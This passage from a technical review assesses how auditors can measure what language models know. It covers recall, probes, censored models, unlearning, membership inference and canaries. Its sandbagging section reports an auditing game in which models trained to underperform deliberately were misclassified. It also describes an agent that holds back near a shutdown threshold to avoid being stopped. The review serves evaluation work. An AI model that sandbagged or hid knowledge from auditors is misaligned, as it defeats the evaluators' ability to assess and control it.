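The simplest explanation for a failure is that the auditor asked in the wrong way. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only queries to measure how much this matters in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they gave the model the passage preceding it, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If the model was right more than half the time on either task, they called the fact "encoded".

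They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in both directions and with two phrasings each. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it was usually right on all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded between 95 and 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of those when they had to answer at once, and 11 or 12 per cent even when they could reason first. Across 104 statistical tests, rephrasing a question made no significant difference. Reversing a question did make a significant difference, lowering GPT-5's accuracy on the facts it had encoded from 82.9 to 74 per cent. Allowing it to reason first cut that gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In a multiple-choice format, the models did no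 worse on reversed questions than on the originals.

An auditor who gets no answer to "Where does she live?" should therefore also ask "Who lives at 14 Mill Lane?", let the model reason before it answers, and test whether it can pick the address from a list. Rephrasing the first question five more times would probably reveal less, if the result for Wikipedia facts also holds for facts like this one.

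Calderon and colleagues used only the models' answers to decide which facts were "encoded", and did not look inside the models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model gave it correctly under a very helpful prompt, so in an audit it would count as expressed knowledge. However, that prompt was the source passage itself, which an auditor can copy from Wikipedia but not from an unknown web page that mentions a private address. They also required a model to pass all four questions, which makes failures of recall look more common than they would to an auditor who counts any correct answer.

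The same experiment also covered rare facts, which older models often got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3 per cent from the least-viewed pages and 84.6 per cent from the most-viewed. In the strongest models, then, a wrong answer about an obscure subject is weak evidence that the fact is missing. However, even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page is easier to find than most people's addresses, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond Wikipedia.

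Refusals cause a different problem, because the model has not attempted the question. If it refuses 200 of the 300 questions and gets the other 100 wrong, the auditor can still conclude that someone using these prompts would get a correct answer at most 1 per cent of the time. But only the 100 attempted questions test the model's knowledge, which raises the limit to 3 per cent. Those 100 may also be unrepresentative. If the model declines to give the steps of a hazardous procedure but answers harmless background questions, the test misses the knowledge that the auditor most wanted to measure. The report should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

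A filter can also block a correct answer after the model has written it, so the auditor sees only an apology, an error or an empty reply. A score of zero then shows only that the deployed system gave no correct answers on the day of the test. The provider may loosen the filter later, and if the model's weights are public, anyone can run the model without it.

### Knowledge stored but not expressed

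A model can also fail to give the correct answer when nobody has trained it to refuse and no filter intervenes. An auditor with access to token probabilities may be able to see how much probability the model gave the correct answer. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that answered "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington State, but gave Olympia a high probability. They tested Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on questions drawn from DBpedia, a public database of general facts. The model's most probable token matched the correct answer in 17.2 per cent of cases, and one of its five most probable tokens did so in 57.9 per cent.

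This comparison probably exaggerates how much the model knows. A token is often only a fragment of an answer, and Tao and colleagues counted a match whenever a token shared three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Ber" would match Bern even if the model was about to write "Berlin". When they looked at the top 100 tokens instead of the top five, Llama 3 8B outscored the much larger Llama 3 70B on questions about popular films, by 69.7 per cent to 56.9. They conclude that larger models do not necessarily store more, but accidental matches seem at least as likely an explanation.

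Their results on the answer "unsure" are easier to interpret. The prompts allowed this reply, and on DBpedia more than half of Llama 3 8B's responses were "unsure", empty or otherwise uninformative. When the researchers blocked "unsure", Llama 3 70B's score on the most popular subjects rose from 11.2 to 23 per cent. An auditor who lets a model answer "unsure" will therefore underestimate what it knows. Blocking words requires some control over how the software picks tokens, but an auditor with only an API can at least rerun the test without offering "unsure" as an option.

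*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides a stricter way to measure the gap between what a model stores and what it expresses. It defines knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Each correct answer to a question is paired with each plausible wrong answer. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, averaged over all wordings of the question. The model has full knowledge of the fact if the correct answer scores higher in every pair. K is closely related to the AUC, but it compares correct and wrong answers to one question instead of members and non-members.

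K depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores, all based on token probabilities:

- the probability that the model generates the answer
- the same probability, adjusted for the length of the answer
- the probability that the model replies "True" when it sees the answer and has to judge whether it is correct

The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations as it processes a question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions so it could not learn the test answers. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than the best external score, by a statistically significant margin.

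One of their examples shows how the measure works. The question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, had a probability of 0.761 of generating "BMW" and only 0.012 of generating "Volvo". When answers were scored by this probability, the correct one scored higher in three of the eight pairs. It scored higher in five when the model judged each answer true or false, and in all eight with the internal score. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

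The full study covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal score gave a higher K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, so an external K of 0.50 would correspond to an internal K of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

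The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56 per cent of the questions every answer was wrong. They then added the right answer to the candidates for those questions. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. An auditor who relied on repeated sampling would have concluded that the model did not know these facts, and tens of thousands of further samples might not have changed that conclusion.

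How much this matters to an auditor depends on whether recognising an answer counts as knowing it. The probe can select the right manufacturer only after someone has put it on the list. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among answers the models had generated, average accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. For the hazardous procedure, a model that can recognise a correct step is less worrying than one that can write it down. But the model may later reveal hidden knowledge under a prompt the auditor didn't think of.

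That last possibility also limits what *Inside-Out* can show. Its definition of knowledge averages over many wordings of a question, but the study used only one wording of each to reduce computation. A later paper, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, suggests that the right prompt would bring out some apparently hidden knowledge. The models in *Inside-Out* were also small by current standards, and the size of the gap in larger ones is unknown. Even the study's external scores used token probabilities, which an auditor who sees only text doesn't have.

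### Knowledge suppressed by later training

Some developers train models to withhold information the models learned earlier. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refuse to answer or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly, which is how the researchers could tell that they had the information.

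False answers are harder for an auditor to handle than refusals, because they look just like ignorance. Casademunt and colleagues asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions, ten times each, and compared the replies with more than 1,500 reference facts. They counted a fact as found if more of the ten replies stated it than contradicted it. Several techniques made the answers more truthful, and the strongest also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers. When asked to classify its own replies as true or false, a censored model did almost as well as an uncensored one. An auditor with API access can run the same check, though the result isn't proof in any single case. The study's rate of false answers doesn't generalize, because the researchers picked the questions that produced the least accurate answers.

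Researchers can measure how often auditors uncover suppressed knowledge only in models whose secrets they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of these models. One would hint at a secret word but never say it, another followed a concealed instruction, and the third gave advice suited to a man or a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. The researchers confirmed that each model used its secret about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the secret openly. They then had a smaller language model act as the auditor, told it what kind of secret to look for, and allowed it one guess, or five for the concealed instruction.

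When the questions asked for the secret directly, the best methods used only the model's input and output text, and they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the instruction and the user's gender. Every method largely failed to find the secret word in the main test. Methods that examined the model's activations also helped with the instruction and the gender, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The activations revealed more when the model was answering ordinary questions and had to use what it knew.

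So white-box access is not always better than black-box access for finding a secret. In an earlier draft, the white-box methods looked much better at finding the secret word, but only because of how the researchers had trained the model. An auditor with an ordinary API should still expect to score below 90 per cent, because some of the text-only methods need control over the conversation that standard APIs do not always offer, and because no one tells a real auditor what kind of secret to look for. Cywiński and colleagues also note that their models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, and that secrets from a longer and more complex training process might be harder to find.

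### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A sandbagging model attempts the questions and gets them wrong, so an auditor can't detect it by counting refusals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse false suspicion. The third was a small model padded out to look larger than it was. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

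In the first phase, the auditing team had 160 person-hours. Unlike an auditor with only an API, they had the weights, but they were not allowed to train the models. They relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. They judged all three honest models to be sandbagging, and the one model they considered fit for release was a sandbagger. Its mistakes closely resembled those of a genuinely weaker model. The team also used probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. The probes gave better indications, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team did not trust the results enough to use them.

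In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models, which raised the team's score to two out of five. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from a test restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that test, though the team ran out of time to try it everywhere. It also improved some of the honest models, so a jump in a model's test score after training does not prove that the model was holding back. Restoring performance may be enough for an auditor who needs to know what a model can do, rather than whether it was hiding something, but it requires the ability to train the model.

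The sandbaggers were hard to catch because a capable team had disguised them. In an easier trial round, text-based methods mostly worked but missed one sandbagger. The study involved ten models and one auditing team, too few to estimate how often such an audit fails. The researchers had also directly trained the models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own could be easier to catch if it wrote out its reasoning, or harder if it adapted to resist the auditor.

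An auditor without access to the model might still learn something from the order of its scores. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, analyse a hypothetical agent that takes a series of tests for dangerous abilities. Each dangerous act earns it a reward, which is also its test score. If its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down; otherwise it goes on to act without supervision. The agent's best strategy is to hold back when its total gets close to the threshold. In a simulation with 50 tests, scores from 0 to 90 and a threshold of 1,000, the agent chose the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tests and then mixed in safer ones. With a threshold of 200, it held back sooner and more strongly.

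An incompetent agent has no reason to change its behaviour as its total score rises, so such a change could distinguish it from an agent that is deliberately underperforming. Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test based on the sequence of scores alone, but they have studied it only in simulations, with an agent that understands exactly how the evaluation works. A language model that underperformed evenly from the first question would not show this change.

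### Claims to have removed knowledge

A developer may say that a model lacks certain knowledge because they removed it, either by unlearning or by filtering. Unlearning is extra training after the main training, intended to make the model lose what it has learned. Filtering means deleting the relevant documents before training starts, and it gives stronger reason to believe that the knowledge is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, describes evidence that safety training often puts a "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them.

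The most detailed comparison is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main corpus. In another, they ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and restored the harmless ones. They compared these models with one that had learned from the full corpus and then undergone circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of the unwanted subject.

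The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. Choosing the longest of the four options scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the alternatives.

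| Test | Access needed | Model with filtered data | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | Black-box for multiple choice | Knows little | Knows about as little |
| Questions with a passage that contains the answer | Black-box | Answers well | Does badly |
| Questions after training on unrelated text | White-box | Still knows little | Knowledge soon returns |
| Questions after training on the removed subject | White-box | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Knowledge returns much sooner |

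An auditor who could only ask questions would have found the two models about equally unable to answer. But further training, even on ordinary encyclopedia text, restored the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. The filtered model resisted relearning through about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the alternatives withstood.

On the version without visible alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. This is some evidence that they did not reconstruct the deleted knowledge from hints in the remaining documents. But these models were fairly small, and the questions were about separate facts. A larger model might piece together more.

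Later studies support the ranking of filtering above unlearning, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which does less damage to the knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Filtering was more effective for larger models, and it slowed the largest model's medical learning by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during the main training run. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text in fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone.

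An auditor with only API access needs just one correct, hard-to-guess answer to disprove a claim that the model no longer has the knowledge. The same answer is weaker evidence against a claim that the developer filtered the training data, because the model could have inferred the fact or used a search tool even if the developer deleted every relevant document. If every answer is wrong, that confirms neither claim.

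The second row of the table suggests a further check that works through an API. The auditor can give the model a passage that contains the answer and then ask the question. If the model fails but can answer from similar passages on other subjects, something is probably suppressing its answers. If it succeeds, it may have lacked the information before. The check isn't conclusive, because a filter on the deployed system could also cause the failure, and a developer can combine training-data filtering with circuit breaking. Even if filtering did remove the knowledge from the model, a deployed system with a search tool could still look it up and use it.

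Developers' descriptions of filtering are often too vague to test. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer removed sexual content and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all the data for the main training run, but the description gives no quantities or error rates.

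If Beam gave the private person's address without using a search tool, the auditor would have good reason to think the scrubbing had missed something. The auditor would learn very little from a failure to answer, because a model trained on unscrubbed data would probably also fail when an address appears on only one or two pages. A useful test of a claim that data was scrubbed needs facts that a comparable model trained on unscrubbed data gets right.

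## Can an auditor tell whether a given text was in the training data?

A developer may claim that it removed a document from its training data, or a novelist may claim that the developer trained on her book. An auditor who can't search the training data to check such claims can try membership inference, which mostly relies on a model assigning higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it wasn't.

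The usual measure is the average log-likelihood. For a text x of L tokens, it is

LL(x) = (1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to L,

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading all the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product of the probabilities into a sum, and dividing by L makes long and short texts comparable. A three-token passage with a probability of 0.36 has an LL of −0.34, using natural logarithms. A value closer to zero means a more predictable text, and the simplest test flags a text as a member if its LL is above some threshold.

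That test is crude because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model saw them in training. A standard clause from a rental contract will score well with a model that never saw the contract, and an experimental poem may score badly even if it was in the training data. Better methods therefore compare the score with a second one that accounts for how predictable the text is in itself.

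### Estimating the probabilities from text alone

An API that returns only text hides every term in the formula. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimate the terms by sampling. Their method, WPMIA, works with whole words because an outsider may not know how the model divides text into tokens. It has five steps:

1. The auditor sends the passage up to a certain word, tells the model to reply with the next word only, and repeats this M times.
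2. Each reply earns credit for how close it is in meaning to the word that really comes next. The average credit is the estimated probability of that word.
3. The auditor does the same at every position in the passage and averages the logarithms. This gives an estimated LL, called LL₀.
4. The auditor repeats the whole process with several known non-members pasted in front of the passage, which gives LLₙ, and again with several known members in front, which gives LLₘ.
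5. The membership score is (LLₙ − LLₘ) / LL₀. A higher score is stronger evidence of membership.

The partial credit in step 2 compensates for having few samples. If the model gives the right word a probability of 5 per cent, ten samples will miss it 60 per cent of the time. Counting exact matches would then give an estimate of zero, which has no logarithm. Niu and colleagues add a tiny constant to prevent this, but a single word with no credit would still contribute −18.4 to the sum and outweigh the rest. Their rule therefore gives each reply a credit of exp((c − 1)/τ), where c is its similarity in meaning to the right word, as measured by a separate language model, and τ sets how strict the rule is. At the τ of 0.1 that they used for commercial models, the exact word gets 1, a word with a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.14, and one with a similarity of 0.3 gets almost nothing.

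Steps 4 and 5 use a pattern from earlier research, which is that putting unfamiliar text before a passage tends to lower the model's probabilities more if the passage is a member. In an invented example, a member has an LL₀ of −2.0, which falls to −2.6 after the non-members and to −2.1 after the members. Its score is (−2.6 + 2.1)/−2.0, or 0.25. A non-member whose three values are −2.4, −2.5 and −2.4 scores 0.04.

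Most of the method's accuracy comes from these added texts. Niu and colleagues tested each part of the method on 64-token passages with Pythia, an open model trained on the Pile. LL alone had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Adding the comparison with non-members raised it to 0.77, and adding the members raised it to 0.86.

They also ran WPMIA on three commercial models from 2025, with 240 short passages from Wikipedia, half of them presumed members.

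| Model | AUC | Members caught at a 5 per cent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 22 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 37 per cent |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.91 | 67 per cent |

On average, the method caught 42 per cent of the members. To save money, Niu and colleagues took only 10 samples per word from these models, compared with 100 from most of the open ones. On Pythia, cutting the samples from 100 to 10 lowered the AUC for 32-token passages from 0.84 to 0.68, so an auditor who paid for more samples might do better. Even with 10 samples, each passage of about 33 words took around 1,000 requests, and the run on GPT-5-Chat cost $267. An auditor would have to test excerpts from the novel, because a 90,000-word book would take 2.7 million requests.

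The false positive rate is also uncertain. Five per cent of 120 non-member passages is six, and a test that wrongly flags six of them could have a true false positive rate anywhere between about 2 and 11 per cent.

### When the reference examples are wrong

WPMIA needs example texts that the auditor already knows were or were not in the training data. Niu and colleagues measured how much this matters on Pythia, using seven examples of each kind and 32-token passages.

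| Examples placed in front of the passage | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 14 correctly labelled | 0.85 |
| 2 of the 14 under the wrong label | 0.80 |
| 6 of the 14 under the wrong label | 0.49 |
| Correctly labelled, but taken from the code-sharing site GitHub | 0.57 |
| Machine-written imitations of members and non-members | 0.75 |

With six wrong labels, the method does no better than chance, and the auditor could not tell this from the scores. A developer who commissions an audit can supply known members, but an outside auditor has to guess. Niu and colleagues suggest using texts from sources that developers usually include, such as Wikipedia, as members and private or recent documents as non-members. No one has measured how wrong labels affect the method on commercial models, where the auditor is most likely to get them wrong.

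### Two other text-only methods

*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) introduced SimMIA a few months earlier. SimMIA also samples one word at a time. It uses known non-members but no known members, and it averages per-word ratios instead of first estimating the likelihood of the whole passage. Yi and Li report an AUC of 0.87 on Claude Haiku 4.5, but when Niu and colleagues ran SimMIA on the same model and benchmark, they got 0.61. Yi and Li had found that results vary with the choice of non-member examples, but only by about 3 AUC points in their tests on Pythia. That is far too little to explain a 26-point gap, so an auditor would be taking a risk by relying on either figure.

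Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use a simpler procedure. They give the model the first half of a text, ask it to continue, and collect 50 or 100 continuations. They calculate how much of the real second half consists of word sequences that also appear in a continuation. They then combine the results into one score per text, for instance by keeping the best match. This method uses far fewer resources than sampling word by word. It achieved an AUC of 0.83 on GPT-4o with one set of Wikipedia texts.

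### Could the dates alone explain the results?

All of these figures depend on which texts the researchers counted as members. No outsider can check the corpus of a commercial model, so the researchers used dates to decide which texts were members. WikiMIA-25, the benchmark for the three commercial models above, takes its members from Wikipedia entries about events added in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members from entries added between March and September 2025. Yi and Li assume that the models were trained on the older entries and could not have been trained on the newer ones.

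The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the two groups differ in ways unrelated to training. A passage that mentions Covid-19 can't date from 2016, so a program could sort many of the passages correctly without using the model at all.

Das and colleagues built a classifier that never queried a model and looked only at which words a passage contained, not their order. They tested it on the original WikiMIA benchmark, whose members come from articles written before 2017 and whose non-members come from articles written after the start of 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier caught 94.7 per cent of the members at a 5 per cent false positive rate. On the same benchmark and at the same rate, WPMIA caught between 35 and 41 per cent on average across four open models, depending on the length of the passages. When a membership test does worse than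 a program with no access to the model, its results do not show that it detects membership.

Neither Niu and colleagues nor Yi and Li report a comparison of this kind for WikiMIA-25. Its two groups are at least eight years apart, so a word-based classifier would probably separate them well too.

The dates may explain why the reference examples help so much. The known members that an auditor pastes in front of a passage come from 2015 and 2016, and the known non-members come from 2025. A passage from 2016 fits better after other passages from 2016 than after news from 2025. A language model would therefore give it a higher probability after the known members, and WPMIA would score it as a member, whether or not the model had trained on it. This would also explain the poor results with correctly labelled examples from GitHub, which match neither group. An experiment on passages from a single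 period could test whether this explanation is right.

Hallinan and colleagues came close to running that experiment. They built a harder benchmark by pairing two versions of the same Wikipedia summary. The version from the end of 2016 was the member, and a version edited in 2024 or later was the non-member. The AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.55 on GPT-4o and from 0.84 to 0.57 on GPT-4. Part of the fall must come from the overlap between versions, since a model that can continue the old summary can often continue much of the new one. But on LLaMA-65B, an older model from Meta, the AUC was 0.64 on both benchmarks, so the gap in dates does not explain everything.

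Hallinan and colleagues take the results as a sign that OpenAI's newer models protect their training data better. Another reading is that GPT-4o learned a great deal about events before its cutoff and nothing about later ones, so its continuations share more words with the real text when that text is about earlier events. In that case, the high score on the easier benchmark measured knowledge of events, which the model could have learned from many sources.

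### Tests on matched data

To test a method fairly, researchers need members and non-members that differ only in whether the model trained on them. Wang and colleagues found such groups in the training runs of open models. Pythia's developers shuffled its training data, published the order and saved copies of the model during training. Wang and colleagues used a copy from step 97,000 of 143,000, which was more than 95 per cent of the way through its first pass over the data. Texts it had already trained on are members, and texts it had not yet reached are non-members. Because the data was shuffled, neither group is newer or more polished than the other.

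Researchers first checked that the texts alone did not reveal which ones had been in Pythia's training data. Without access to the model, they trained classifiers on 4,000 texts from the training data and 4,000 from outside it. The classifiers' AUCs on new texts ranged from 0.49 to 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers then ran six published membership tests on five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Every AUC fell between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

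One of the six was ReCaLL, which introduced the idea of pasting non-members in front of a passage. Niu and colleagues report that it reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90 on the original WikiMIA benchmark with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. On matched data it scored between 0.487 and 0.498. The models differ in size, but a method that detected membership should still beat chance when the dates match.

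The result does not directly apply to audits of commercial systems. All six tests need token probabilities or the weights, so *CheckMIABench* did not cover the text-only methods WPMIA, SimMIA and n-gram coverage. Wang and colleagues studied only models with up to 7 billion parameters, and they note that earlier research had some success with particular kinds of text, such as code. Still, the text-only methods have less information to work with, because they must estimate from samples the same probabilities that the six tests could read directly.

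WPMIA and SimMIA were also tested on MIMIR, a benchmark whose members and non-members don't differ in date. Its members come from the training portion of the Pile and its non-members from the test portion, and SimMIA's average AUC on it was about 0.70. But MIMIR excludes non-members that share too many short word sequences with the training data, so the remaining non-members are unusually distinctive. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier using only the words in each text reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some parts of MIMIR.

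### The most expensive test

The six tests may have failed because they used little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest tests in the field, which needs many reference models. The researchers train each reference model on a random half of a pool of texts, so for any text in the pool, about half of the models have seen it and half have not. They then compare how well the two groups predict the text and check which group the model under test resembles more.

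Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million texts each. For models trained in the ordinary way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It did not rise steadily with model size; a model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC, and the largest model scored 0.55. Adding reference models soon made little difference, and doubling them from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent.

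So there is a weak membership signal on fairly chosen data, and it grows with repetition. Training a model for ten passes over the same data raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. Texts from late in training were easier to detect than early ones, and long texts were easier to detect than short ones.

Verdicts on single texts were unstable. For many texts in the training data, the probability of a correct verdict was close to one half, and changing only the random order of that data could move it above or below one half. An auditor's finding that a particular novel was in the corpus might therefore be a chance result of that order.

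An outside auditor could not run this test on a commercial model because it requires the training method, a pool of texts like the real corpus, and enough computing power to train over a hundred copies. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what tests using less computing power could achieve in the same setting. Yet one such test, with less information, reached a much higher AUC of 0.91 on GPT-5-Chat. One explanation is that GPT-5-Chat is far larger and was trained on the Wikipedia entries of 2015 and 2016 many times, through copies that spread across the web. Another is that the test detected differences in the texts' dates. WikiMIA-25 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

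### How many of the flagged texts are members?

Suppose the rates for the commercial models are right, and the test flags 42 per cent of members at a 5 per cent false positive rate. If 100 out of 1,000 novels are members, the test flags 42 members and 45 non-members, so only 48 per cent of the flagged novels are members.

The general formula is

share of flagged texts that are members = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)),

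where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and b is the base rate, the share of all the candidates that are members. If half the candidates are members, 89 per cent of the flags are right. If only 1 per cent are, the figure drops to 8 per cent. The same test can therefore be useful for well-known novels, which developers probably collected, and close to worthless for obscure web pages. An auditor without the corpus doesn't know b and can only report the result for a range of values.

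The share of flags that are correct also depends on the model. If 10 per cent of the tested texts were in the training data, 60 per cent of the flags would be correct for GPT-5-Chat but only 33 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A negative result is also weak evidence. In the example, the test leaves 913 novels unflagged, and 58 of them were in the training data. The probability that an unflagged novel was in the training data is therefore 6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before the test.

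If 10 per cent of the novels tested were in the training data and a test caught 42 per cent of those, its false positive rate would have to be 0.25 per cent for about 95 per cent of its flags to be correct. To show that the rate is that low, an auditor would have to run the test on about 1,200 texts known not to be in the training data and get no false positives, since zero false positives in n trials gives an upper limit of 3/n on the rate. Those texts would have to resemble the novels being tested in every other way.

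### Why nobody can measure the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this last condition is impossible to meet for a commercial model. They treat a membership test as a statistical hypothesis test, as a court might. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the novel, and behaviour that would be very unlikely under that hypothesis is strong evidence against it.

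To say how unlikely a test is to wrongly flag a novel as training data, someone has to know how the model would have behaved without that novel. Zhang and colleagues imagine that the developer tosses a coin just before training to decide whether to keep the novel in the corpus, and changes nothing else. The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags the novel when the developer has taken it out. Estimating this rate would mean retraining the model without the novel, probably many times. Hayes and colleagues could do this with small models, but the auditor has only one finished model and doesn't know what is in the corpus.

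Researchers have tried several ways around this, most commonly running the test on texts that are certainly not in the corpus, usually because they are too new, and counting how many it flags. Niu and colleagues do this with the entries from 2025. Zhang and colleagues object that, even apart from the difference in dates, the count concerns other texts and not the novel itself. Suppose that in half of all possible training runs without this novel, the resulting model would still predict its text very well, and that no other book has this property. The test would flag none of 1,000 newer novels, giving a measured false positive rate of zero, but the real risk of a false accusation over this novel would be one in two.

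Other researchers compare texts written closer together in time, such as scientific papers from the month before a model's cutoff and the month after, which look much alike. This helps only with texts from around the cutoff. The cutoff may also be uncertain, and the developer may have last collected from that source a year earlier, in which case none of the papers assumed to be in the training data would be in it.

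A third idea is to compare a published text with versions that the author kept private, and to conclude that a model trained on the published chapter if it predicts that chapter much better than unpublished drafts of it. One problem is that a final version usually reads better than a draft. A more serious problem is that publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and that the books could equally have been about a boy called Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every passage of the books from its corpus, the model would still find "Harry Potter" far more predictable than "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require a world in which all of those pages were about Leo Osborne.

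An auditor does not always need proof that a text was in the training data. A score of unknown reliability can still help the auditor decide which hundred texts to ask the developer about. But the audit report should not give a percentage chance that any single text was included, and a publisher should not accuse a developer based on the score.

### Canaries

Zhang and colleagues propose randomizing the text instead of the training. For example, before publishing an article, a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides this string, called a canary, in the page, where a web crawler will collect it but hardly any human reader will see it. Once the model is released, the newspaper uses it to score all 1,000 strings and checks where the canary ranks.

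If the string never reached the training corpus, the chance that the newspaper happened to pick the one the model ranks first is 1 in 1,000, so a first place gives a p-value of 0.001. More generally, the probability that the chosen string ranks among the top k of n by chance is at most k/n, so a place in the top ten of 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.01.

The calculation requires no knowledge of the corpus or the training, and it holds even for a model with quirks, because the newspaper controls the draw. It also avoids the Harry Potter problem, since nobody reviews a random string. The newspaper can strengthen the evidence by using more canaries. If it draws three, each from its own list of 1,000, the chance that all three rank in the top ten by accident is one in a million.

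But the newspaper has to do this before the developer collects the data, so it is too late for a novel that came out ten years ago without a canary. The newspaper must also keep a record of the lists and the draw that others can trust, or the developer can reply that the newspaper chose the string afterwards.

In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the score is the model's loss on each string (the negative average log-likelihood), which an API that returns only text does not show. An auditor could instead estimate a score by sampling. The p-value would still be valid, as it would for any score that treats all the strings alike, but the test might rarely succeed. A model that has not learned any of the strings will probably produce none of them, so all 1,000 will tie. A low rank is no evidence that the article was absent, because the developer's software may have stripped out hidden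 text, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to learn it. Putting the same string into many articles would help with the second problem, since repetition makes text easier to detect.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a random pattern spread through a text's wording. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model writes or rephrases the text with a preference for green words too slight for readers to notice. A model trained on enough of this text picks up some of the preference, and the key's owner can check for this by counting the green words in the model's output.

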